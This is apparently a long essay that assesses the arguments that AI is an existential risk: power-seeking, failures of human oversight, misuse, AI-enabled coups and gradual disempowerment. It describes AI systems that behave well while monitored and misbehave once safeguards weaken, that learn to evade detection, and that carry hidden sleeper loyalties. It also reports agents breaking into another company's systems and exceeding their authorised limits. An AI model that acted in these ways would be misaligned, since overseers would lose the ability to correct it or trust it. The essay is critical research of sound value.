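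The Russian roulette game is contrived, because staying alive normally leaves an agent with more choices than risking death. Gallow would be right to reply that what is normal for people may not be normal for a superintelligence, and that someone would still have to show that disempowering humanity leaves more choices open. It might leave fewer, since dealing with other agents requires many decisions. He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

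The two philosophers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find some truth in the thesis, and both think ignorance of a system's goals is a poor basis for predicting that it will take over the world. A convincing argument needs information about the system's goals and opportunities.

### How many systems have to seek power

Defenders can reply that they do not need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as Thorstad states it. That claim concerns a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. Even if most systems had scruples like Thorstad's, a few without them might be enough. Tarsney similarly says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

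The chance that at least one system seeks power can be much higher than the chance for any particular system. If each of ten systems has a 5% chance, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The chances would probably not be independent, since companies use similar methods and data. In the extreme case, where all ten systems turn out the same way, the probability that any of them seeks power stays at 5%. But if any of them did, all ten would seek power at once.

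The fourth premise also requires less power-seeking than Thorstad's third claim. Carlsmith's threshold is about a trillion dollars of damage, and a system could do that much while trying to control a few banks or data centres. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI systems with nation-states, which usually seek power without obliterating their competitors, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people in other countries. Such states can still do enormous harm, so the comparison gives more reason to doubt extinction than to doubt the fourth premise. But states often hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and a much more capable AI system might not have that reason for restraint.

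This reply makes the premise easier to defend, but it requires more evidence. Instrumental convergence appealed to many people because it seemed to predict power-seeking from almost no information about a system's goals. Someone who says that only a few systems will seek power has to use evidence about training to explain why those few will have goals that favour it and won't care enough about people to refrain. A few rogue systems might also face many loyal ones, which would make the fifth premise harder to support.

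### Power-seeking as part of a character

Another version of the premise does not derive power-seeking from goals in general. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticises the general argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that people who predict inevitable doom have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience, tidy stories about how AI systems will behave often turn out to be wrong, and people who do not build them underestimate how often this happens.

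He objects in particular to the assumption that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. According to Amodei, Anthropic's research shows that models are psychologically much more complicated. They acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing that developers first train them on.

If Amodei is right, a system might seek power because it has acquired the character of someone who does. Human writing includes many tyrants and swindlers, and science-fiction machines that turn on their makers. A model that has learned to imitate them might slip into one of these roles in an unusual situation, or further training might accidentally strengthen the role. The system would not have to calculate that power is useful for its goals, just as an ambitious politician may want high office without a plan for using it.

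This version avoids the assumption that goals are random, which caused problems for the theorems. But human writing includes far more people who would never try to take over a country than people who would, and developers deliberately train models to play a helpful and honest character. The persona version therefore explains how power-seeking could arise, but not how often it will. It is easier to study, because researchers can examine the personas of existing models, whereas nobody can observe a randomly chosen superintelligence.

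Amodei's criticism weakens Bostrom's thesis less than it may appear to, because having many goals does not make power less useful. A system with fifty goals could find money useful for forty of them. Having many goals does make it more likely that some of them conflict with taking power by harmful means, as Thorstad's bank robbery example is meant to show.

### When the premise is strongest

The conditions that make power-seeking likely are easier to see if we treat it as a gamble. Let *p* be the system's chance of success and *S* the value, by its own standards, of what it could achieve if it succeeded. Let *F* be the value of the result if it failed, *N* the value of what it could achieve without trying, and *C* the value it would lose by harming people along the way. If the system weighs these things rationally, it will seek power when

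*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *N*.

Suppose *S* is 0.9, *N* is 0.5, and *F* and *C* are both 0. The system will make the attempt if its chance of success is above 56%.

Long-range goals raise *S* compared with *N*, because acquiring and using power takes time. Gallow describes a system whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Accumulating resources would only delay the milk, so it would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. A coding agent that cares only about finishing this afternoon's task is in a similar position. A system whose goal is to maximize a company's profits over the next twenty years would have much more use for power, and would also lose more if somebody replaced it.

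Weak constraints keep *C* small. In the example, if *C* is raised to 0.2, the system needs a 78% chance of success to make the attempt, and at 0.4 it would not try even if success were certain. A system might also refuse to use certain means, whatever the benefits. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. Developers do know something, because they can train a system to dislike power-seeking, but the training may fail in situations they did not foresee.

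How well the system would do without power also matters. If *N* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, with *C* back at 0, the system needs an 89% chance of success instead of 56%. A system that can get most of what it wants by cooperating therefore has less reason to risk seeking power, even if its goals differ slightly from what its developers intended.

The premise is stronger still if the system has a good chance of succeeding in seizing power. Near-absolute power, if within reach, would attract agents with very different goals. The chance of success depends partly on the system's abilities and partly on what it is up against, including human safeguards and rival AI systems. A system with bad goals and few scruples may therefore behave well while it expects misbehavior to be caught, then misbehave once it is given more access or the safeguards weaken.

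## The premise that people will fail to keep control

A system that would seize power if it could can cause an existential catastrophe only if people put it to use and fail to correct its misbehaviour, and the damage then grows until nearly all of humanity has lost control. Carlsmith treats these as separate steps, so a reader can accept that dangerous systems will exist and still expect people to manage them.

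Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* assumes that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed. Whether this assumption is justified depends on what "capable" means. If a capable system is one that would overcome any resistance people might offer, the assumption is true almost by definition, but it becomes much harder to show that anyone will build such a system. If the word also covers systems that could succeed only with luck or against weak resistance, a capable system could try and fail. On either reading, the argument needs an account of how people would respond.

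### Why people would deploy a flawed system

Carlsmith starts with reasons to expect people to be cautious. If engineers had never learned to stop planes from crashing, most people would not fly. A cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell. Failures are also expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The systems to worry about are therefore those that work well and seem safe.

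He imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees far cleverer than people. In the laboratory, the chimpanzees do excellent work in return for food and entertainment, but they have no wish to help anyone and would seize power if it got them more food or entertainment. Then a pandemic breaks out. The chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, and more people would die without their help. A politician or general who did without their advice might lose to one who took it. People could know the danger and still find the chimpanzees too useful to leave in the laboratory.

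The people who decide may also bear only a small part of the risk. Suppose that deploying a system would earn its developer $20 billion and bring everyone else another $20 billion in benefits, but with a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, say $1 trillion, so its expected loss is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

and deployment looks profitable. For society as a whole, the expected loss is $100 billion against a benefit of $40 billion. Executives have a stronger motive for care than most polluters do, because the disaster might kill them too. But a single deployment may add so little to the danger that this hardly affects the decision.

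Competition discourages caution. A developer that spends six more months on testing may lose its lead, and if it cuts the testing short, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Carlsmith points out that this outcome is not inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, but regulation, legal liability and market forces seem to have kept them from abandoning safety.

The number of developers matters because a single careless one may be enough. If 20 companies could each deploy much the same dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of recognising the danger, the chance that all 20 hold back is

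0.9^20 ≈ 12%,

assuming that they make their mistakes independently. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to go to the bidder who most overestimates the prize.

Some writers expect safety rules to keep AI out of high-stakes work until it is reliable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers with the case of a hugely influential website that released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. The company withdrew the chatbot briefly, then brought it back, and millions of people kept trusting its answers. The episode is good evidence that some developers are careless, but weaker evidence that hospitals or power grids would adopt AI carelessly, since their rules are much stricter.

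### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 leading developers did halt some of their work, even though this set them back. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

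These decisions count against any version of the premise in which companies always give in to commercial pressure. No law forced the companies to act, and a model earns nothing while its release is delayed. The decisions also show that at least some tests catch misbehaviour before release.

But the pauses are better evidence that developers will react to an obvious problem than that they will hold back a system that seems to work. OpenAI shelved a model that misbehaved in its tests, which is weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that passed them. The pauses were also short and voluntary, and competition still affected what the companies would promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it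 had a significant lead over its competitors.

### How correction works and how it can break

Even if a flawed system is released, people can still correct it. A company may notice that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shut it down. Larger failures would prompt product recalls, new laws or international agreements that would make the next systems safer. Carlsmith thinks this could well be enough to avert catastrophe. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built less nuclear power than they otherwise would have, and governments and scientists have held back from cloning people. Weak systems are also more likely than strong ones to misbehave where people will catch them, so the first warnings may come while the problem is still manageable.

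How much this helps depends on how fast people learn. Suppose that each generation of AI systems has a 4% chance of a failure nobody can reverse. If nothing improves, the chance of at least one such failure in 20 generations is

1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 56%.

If the first generation of advanced AI has a 4% chance of escaping human control, and lessons from smaller failures halve that chance with each new generation, the total chance stays below 8% however many generations follow. The chance falls only if repairs reduce the danger faster than growing capability adds to it, and a very rapid rise in capability would leave little time for repairs.

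A fix may also remove the symptom without removing the cause. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they will not catch. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When Ofria varied the test so that they could not recognise it, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Selection against getting caught produced this behaviour even though the organisms were not intelligent and did not want to deceive anyone.

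For the same reason, a fall in incidents is hard to interpret. It could mean that training has improved, or that the systems have become better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect. A system with long-term aims might behave well for years after deployment, until other events weakened the people watching it.

Finally, people may understand the problem and still fail to act, as with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. If safe AI costs more or performs worse than risky AI, careful developers will be at a disadvantage unless everyone accepts the same limits. Carlsmith concedes that harm from AI might be more sudden and easier to trace than harm from carbon dioxide, and the quick reactions of 2026 support this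 point.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that things would get so far. In a passage quoted in *contra hanson on ai risk*, he objects that a system's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth, when it was not yet superintelligent. The post replies that developers do not know what their models can do, even for some time after training. Developers now test their models much more than this suggests. But METR can no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the most capable systems, and OpenAI did not establish that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so the reply is still partly right.

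### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a detailed version of the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They say that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI is in no position to do any of these. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve them. To manage without people, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. These will take a long time to build, and people could intervene at every major step. They could also refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction, or the data centres AI runs on. To guard against AI persuading people to build such things, Richards and colleagues recommend training and software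 like those used against email scams.

AI depends on people, which makes a sudden extinction in the near future very unlikely. But people's chances to intervene only help if someone takes them. Managers who automate a mine, for example, see it as an investment and have no particular reason to see it as a step towards catastrophe. The checkpoints at which people could stop a dangerous system are also not independent. If five checkpoints each had a 50% chance of stopping such a system, and the chances were independent, only about 3% of these systems would get through. If whatever fooled people at one checkpoint also fooled them at the others, half would get through.

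An AI system's dependence on human labour also protects people less than it may seem to. A dairy farmer depends on cows and so keeps them alive, but the cows have no say in how the farm is run. Richards and colleagues argue about extinction, but a system that needed human labour might still try to decide what people did.

### How a failure could grow

A system that had escaped its developer's control would still be far from controlling humanity. Carlsmith lists what it might try to acquire: money, computing power, access to other people's computers, automated factories and vehicles, human helpers, political influence, new technology and, at worst, weapons. Some of these would help it get others. For example, it could use money to rent computing power, then run more copies of itself to earn more money. But chip factories cost billions of dollars, some experiments cannot be hurried, and the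 system would face whatever defences exist by then, which may include other AI systems.

Grace adds that people owe their power mostly to society rather than to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. We should not expect a system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to outdo a whole society either. It might also lack legal rights, and its owners would probably receive the pay for its work. These are strong reasons to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could take over. They matter less if AI systems come to do most of the world's thinking, and Grace accepts that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over.

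People could lose influence over AI systems even if the systems competed with one another and had no single leader. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans, though no one person or institution rules the world. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most economic and scientific growth.

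AI can gain power without people losing any, because power is not always zero-sum. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. Carlsmith's argument for power-seeking is about the power to do things, so showing that people would lose power requires a further argument.

Bales considers two reasons why AI systems might seek power over people: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. Both apply only to systems within a limited range of ability. Weak systems could not control people, and extremely strong ones would have little use for human labour and face little threat from interference. Even within that range, trade might take less effort and be safer than force, as it often is between countries. But a system that sought unlimited resources could do disastrous harm to people without trying to control them, by taking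 the land and energy they need.

None of this requires a particular story about how the takeover would happen. Any detailed story is improbable because each detail could be wrong, but the chance that one of many possible stories comes true may be much higher. An insurer can expect burglaries in a city without knowing which windows the burglars will break, but the insurer has records of earlier burglaries, and there are no earlier AI takeovers to count. Without a story, it is also hard to check whether every step is possible or whether a new safeguard has reduced the risk. Sceptics can therefore reasonably ask for at least one story with no impossible steps, even if it is not meant as a forecast.

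### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace's comparison with corporations bears most directly on this premise. She objects that the argument for AI risk includes no reason why the constraints that work on corporations would fail on AI systems.

The argument can distinguish AI systems from corporations by adding the premise that the AI systems could act with much less human cooperation than a corporation needs. A corporation's employees can refuse orders, and courts can imprison its directors. It cannot copy its best engineer overnight, and it goes bankrupt without living customers. A large group of AI systems might escape all of these constraints. But the argument then depends on a premise that is false of present systems, which need people for power and hardware, and that will become true only if people automate a great deal of their own work.

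Corporations have sometimes done harm even though they depend on people. The East India Company ruled much of India with a private army of mostly Indian soldiers. A mutiny among them in 1857 led the British government to take over the company's territory the next year. An AI that controlled an army of machines would not depend on soldiers who could mutiny.

### Whether disempowerment is always a catastrophe

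Carlsmith's sixth premise is that losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe, which requires the loss to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the disempowerment of surviving people as existential only if they have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A century under AI rulers might be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if people then overthrew them and regained control of their future.

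It also matters what people lose. Bales describes three kinds of disempowerment:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social ties.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity has no influence over the direction of civilisation.

Permanent incapacitation would clearly be a catastrophe, but disenfranchisement might not be, because it could leave daily life intact. Bales imagines AI systems that take over the rest of the galaxy but leave most of the Earth's resources to humans, who go on governing themselves and living well. Someone who cares mainly about how people's lives go might see no catastrophe in this, while someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in what humanity could do beyond Earth would say humanity had lost nearly everything.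 Bales leaves the question open. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require AI systems far more capable than people, with goals of enormous scope, and he regards the existing arguments for expecting such systems as speculative.

Some people deny the sixth premise because AI systems might be worthy successors. Thorstad mentions that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous than humans. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe allows for this, since he counts any new kinds of moral agent as part of "humanity". AI systems that were conscious, happy and just could in principle fulfil humanity's potential without any humans.

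The earlier premises, however, describe a successor that took power against people's wishes because something was wrong with its goals. It might still use that power well, but the way it took power is a reason to doubt it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we cannot rely on the successor's intelligence to improve its goals either. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be the right choice, and that AI systems may have legitimate claims to political rights. But he wants people to make that choice deliberately, once they understand what is at stake.

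Thorstad also mentions philosophers who hold that creating happy people does not make the world better. On their view, the loss of a long future matters much less. But a takeover that killed or impoverished everyone now alive would still be a disaster, because those people already exist.

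## Arguments that do not need misaligned systems

The core argument depends on AI systems having the wrong goals. But people could also cause a catastrophe with AI that did exactly what they asked, for example by using it to help start a pandemic. The affirmative case therefore includes several arguments, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

The table groups the ten arguments in Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) by the premise each relies on most.

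| Main premise | Arguments | An objection from the same list |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have bad goals | Competent non-aligned agents; second species | It is unclear that AI will tend to have goals that are bad for humans |
| People use AI harmfully | Catastrophic tools; human non-alignment | Developing a dangerous technology doesn't make its use highly likely |
| Competition gets fiercer | Multi-agent dynamics | AI could affect competition in either direction |
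| People hand over decisions or cannot keep up | Loss of control via inferiority; loss of control via speed | People already use software far better than themselves without losing power |
| Nobody understands the systems | Powerful black boxes | People have long used biological products that they did not understand |
| The effects are very large | Large impacts | Electricity also has very large effects |
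| Experts are worried | Expert opinion | None of the groups has shown skill at forecasting such events more than five years ahead |

Only the first row needs AI agents with bad goals.

### Misuse

The argument from misuse is roughly what Grace and Young call "catastrophic tools". Their version leaves unstated that anyone would use the tools. With that step added, it runs:

1. Some technologies that do not exist yet would threaten humanity if people developed them.
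2. AI will speed up their development.
3. AI will give many more people access to them.
4. Somebody will use them, deliberately or by accident, before others have an adequate defence.
5. The damage will amount to an existential catastrophe.

The AI in this argument does not need goals. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals, because the people who launched it did the planning. A system could therefore be dangerous in this way before it had the agentic planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument requires.

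AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives a reason why access to AI matters. Large projects have always needed many workers, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, including, at the extreme, a plan to destroy humanity. If AI can do the work, the planner no longer has to recruit anyone.

Suppose one person in a million would try to cause a global catastrophe if they had the means. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one tries is about 0.1%. If a million people have them, it is

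1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and most attempts would probably fail, but wider access can matter a great deal even if nobody becomes more malicious.

Developers now publish thresholds for dangers of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. These judgements are some evidence for the second premise but weaker evidence for the third, because a well-resourced group already has advantages that most people lack, and neither threshold is set at the point where humanity could die out.

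The best objection is to the last premise. Very few people want to kill everyone, and Grace and Young note that weapons capable of it may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors on remote islands, and AI would also help people develop vaccines. A proponent can reply that nobody has to intend extinction, since a state might build a weapon as a deterrent and then release it by accident, and that some technologies may help attackers much more than defenders. This reply makes a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people more plausible, but gives little reason to expect one from which humanity could never recover.

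### Concentration of power

Obedient AI could also be dangerous if very few people had it. The argument from concentration of power runs:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or hold power today needs many other people to cooperate.
2. AI systems will be able to replace those people.
3. A small group will be able to make the systems loyal to itself.
4. Such a group will use them to take power, and others will fail to stop it.
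5. The rest of humanity will never get that power back.

*AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post that summarises a longer report, supports the first three premises. Even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Robots and AI officials that answered to one person would remove that check. A head of state might arrange this openly, by pushing for military systems that put his orders first. The head of an AI company could do it secretly, by having his systems build a hidden loyalty to him into each new generation until an army bought one. Researchers have made "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

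Economic growth could concentrate power without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead gets proportionally larger, even when everyone is on the same path. With exponential growth, a country that is one year ahead of another stays richer by the same ratio. But suppose that output *t* years from now is proportional to

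1/(*T* − *t*),

so that it would become infinite in year *T*. Ten years before *T*, a country one year ahead has 1.11 times the output of its rival. Two years before *T* it has twice as much, and at 1.1 years it has eleven times as much. Nothing real grows to infinity, so the pattern would have to break down at some point, but by then the leader might be able to dictate terms.

Two doubts about this argument seem serious. One is that other powerful people have strong reasons to prevent a coup, and *AI-enabled coups* itself predicts that militaries will be cautious about fully autonomous weapons. The other is that the ruler's power might not be permanent, since dictators have always died or lost power eventually. The reply is that dictatorships often end when generals defect, people protest or workers strike, and a ruler with AI soldiers and workers would have much less to fear from any of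 these. He could even replace his own supporters. He would still die one day, though, and a coup in one country disempowers humanity only if that country then dominates the others.

The outcome also depends on what the new ruler wants. AI Impacts describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a radical loss. Grace and Young answer that people's values may be fairly similar after enough reflection. That may be so, but people who stage coups are not a random sample of humanity, and their values may still differ from most people's.

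This argument's premise about motive is more secure than the core argument's, because many people have tried to seize power, while the core argument depends on a prediction about what goals future AI systems will have. The weakest point of this argument is the claim that the new regime would last forever.

### What success at alignment changes

If researchers learned to make AI systems pursue exactly the objectives their developers intended, the core argument would fail at Carlsmith's third premise. But the argument from concentration of power would get stronger, because someone plotting to seize power needs systems that reliably follow orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the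 risk of misuse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that misaligned systems would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, and aligned systems a 5% chance that somebody uses them to take over permanently. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, misalignment contributes 10 percentage points of risk and human takeover 2.5. If that chance rises to 90%, misalignment contributes 2 points and human takeover 4.5. The total falls from 12.5% to 6.5%, so the alignment research was worthwhile, but most of the remaining risk now comes from human takeover.

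The risk of misuse depends heavily on whose wishes the system follows. A system trained to refuse to help with a coup would be less useful to a plotter than one that obeyed any order from its owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that such safer alignment methods are possible in principle. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested giving systems values that would make them resist misuse. Another objected that nobody could change those values if they turned out to be terrible. Developers seem to face a trade-off, because leaving a system open to correction could also let the wrong person redirect it.

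The two dangers can also occur together. According to the same discussion, a person attempting a coup would have to trust his AI systems, because most people who could supervise them would oppose the plan. If the systems were secretly misaligned, he would have given them an excellent opportunity to take power. If they handed power back to him, that would be evidence that alignment had worked, although one commenter noted that they might do so only because he was temporarily useful to them.

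### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out an argument of this kind in six claims, which reduce to five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems need human labour and thought.
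2. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. As the systems come to need people less, people will lose the means to steer them, and the results will drift away from what people want.
4. The systems influence one another, so failure in one will make failure in the others more likely.
5. People will end up permanently unable to command resources or influence events.

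In the economy, the mechanism works through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Shops sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because their work is worth something. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose to firms that don't, and less of the money will reach people. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. At worst, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy.

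People could still live on income from shares, or on benefits paid for by taxing AI companies. But benefits would make citizens depend on a state that needed them less and less. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave governments reasons to educate citizens and extend their rights. They compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens as long as it keeps the army and the elite happy. A police force of machines would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and might prevent the crowd from forming. Elections could continue while all this happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise describes how formal authority could persist after people had lost any real influence.

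Culture has depended on people in a different way, because an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear along with them. This has limited how harmful an ideology can be, but the limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and all of this became training data. Another company's model could later produce much the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

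A subtler change could come from people working with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, considers teams of people and AI whose work expresses values that people working without AI would not express. If such teams outcompete people without AI on cost or skill, important work could move away from human values even though people took part in all of it.

The obvious objection is that people would notice and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies have strikes, political movements and changes of mind. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers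 a guess that such scenarios are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Its reasons include that people could deal with the problems as they emerged, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who holds back will lose to competitors who don't. Each company may have an honest AI adviser, and its advice may be to automate or go bankrupt. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argued that corrigibility, roughly how far a system allows people to correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would help anyone who wanted to change course, but it does not remove the competitive pressure on the system's owner.

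Another reply, from *Memetic Capture* (2026), is that people may never notice a loss of influence over culture, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. This is possible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because people's contentment would not be evidence against it. The reply also doesn't apply to job loss, which people generally notice.

The objection seems strong enough to make a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely. It gives less reassurance about the outcome, because Jedlička himself expects conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and the people who oppose automation could lose.

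### Decisive and accumulating risks

The core argument usually ends in an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh (2024) calls "decisive" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too busy with crises and broken infrastructure at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems on its own. The scenario differs from gradual disempowerment, which could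 end with efficient institutions and a booming economy in which people were no longer needed.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. The example supports her claim that damage can spread quickly, but most trade and daily life recovered within a few years. The hypothesis explains how a crisis could become global better than it explains why the crisis would be permanent.

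The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their cash reserves for years, borrowing from one another when they are short, with few failures to prompt stricter rules until the whole system is fragile. AI accidents may likewise come too late to prompt safeguards. The danger would also remain if AI progress stopped short of superintelligence, because it comes from the widespread use of ordinary systems.

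Vredenburgh adds that caution can fail when people judge each decision separately. Suppose that each of 1,000 decisions to deploy AI carries a 0.01% risk of disaster. Each may look well worth taking, but together they carry a risk of

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

### Arguments from size and ignorance

Some arguments on the list are much more general. One is that AI will have very large effects, and large effects tend to bring large risks. Another is that developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a random network until it behaves as they want, so nobody knows how the finished system works. Systems that people do not understand are more likely to have unwanted effects, and if the systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

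These considerations deserve some weight, but we cannot tell from them how much. AI Impacts criticizes the black-box argument for leaving the size of the effect unspecified. If ignorance doubles the risk, a 0.01% chance of catastrophe becomes 0.02% and a 10% chance becomes 20%, and the argument gives us no way to determine which starting figure is right. Grace and Young also point out that "AI" covers a large bundle of technologies, and any bundle that large will have large effects. Electricity companies also have large effects, and nobody regards them as an existential risk for that reason.

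General arguments can still justify looking more closely. If a pilot hears an unfamiliar noise from an engine, she should have someone inspect it, because a crash would be much worse than an unnecessary inspection, but it would be silly to announce that the plane will probably crash. Similarly, the size of AI's effects and the poor understanding of how it works are good reasons to fund research, but assigning a high probability to disaster requires explaining what would go wrong and why people would fail to fix it.

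Another argument appeals to expert opinion. According to Grace and Young, the median members of groups such as AI researchers and forecasters often give human extinction or similar disempowerment a probability between 0.4% and 5%. But these people have presumably heard the other arguments, so their opinions partly reflect those arguments rather than giving a separate reason for concern.

### How far the arguments are independent

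Grace and Young say in a footnote that the ten arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. For instance, the second-species argument and the argument about competent non-aligned agents describe much the same event in different terms, so counting both at full strength would count that event twice.

Several arguments also share premises. If AI never becomes good enough to replace soldiers, officials and most workers, the arguments from concentration of power and gradual disempowerment fail, and the core argument becomes much weaker. The arguments from misuse and from Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms could survive, since they require less capable systems. Nearly all the arguments assume that institutions will fail to correct a serious problem, so evidence that governments respond well to AI would count against most of them.

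Success at alignment weakens the core argument but strengthens the argument about concentration of power. Restricting access to the most dangerous systems involves a similar trade-off, because it makes misuse less likely but a coup more likely. OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). That is a sensible precaution against criminals, but if every developer did the same with every dangerous capability, those capabilities would belong only to the companies, the governments that supervise them and whoever they chose to trust.

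## What the argument needs from present AI systems

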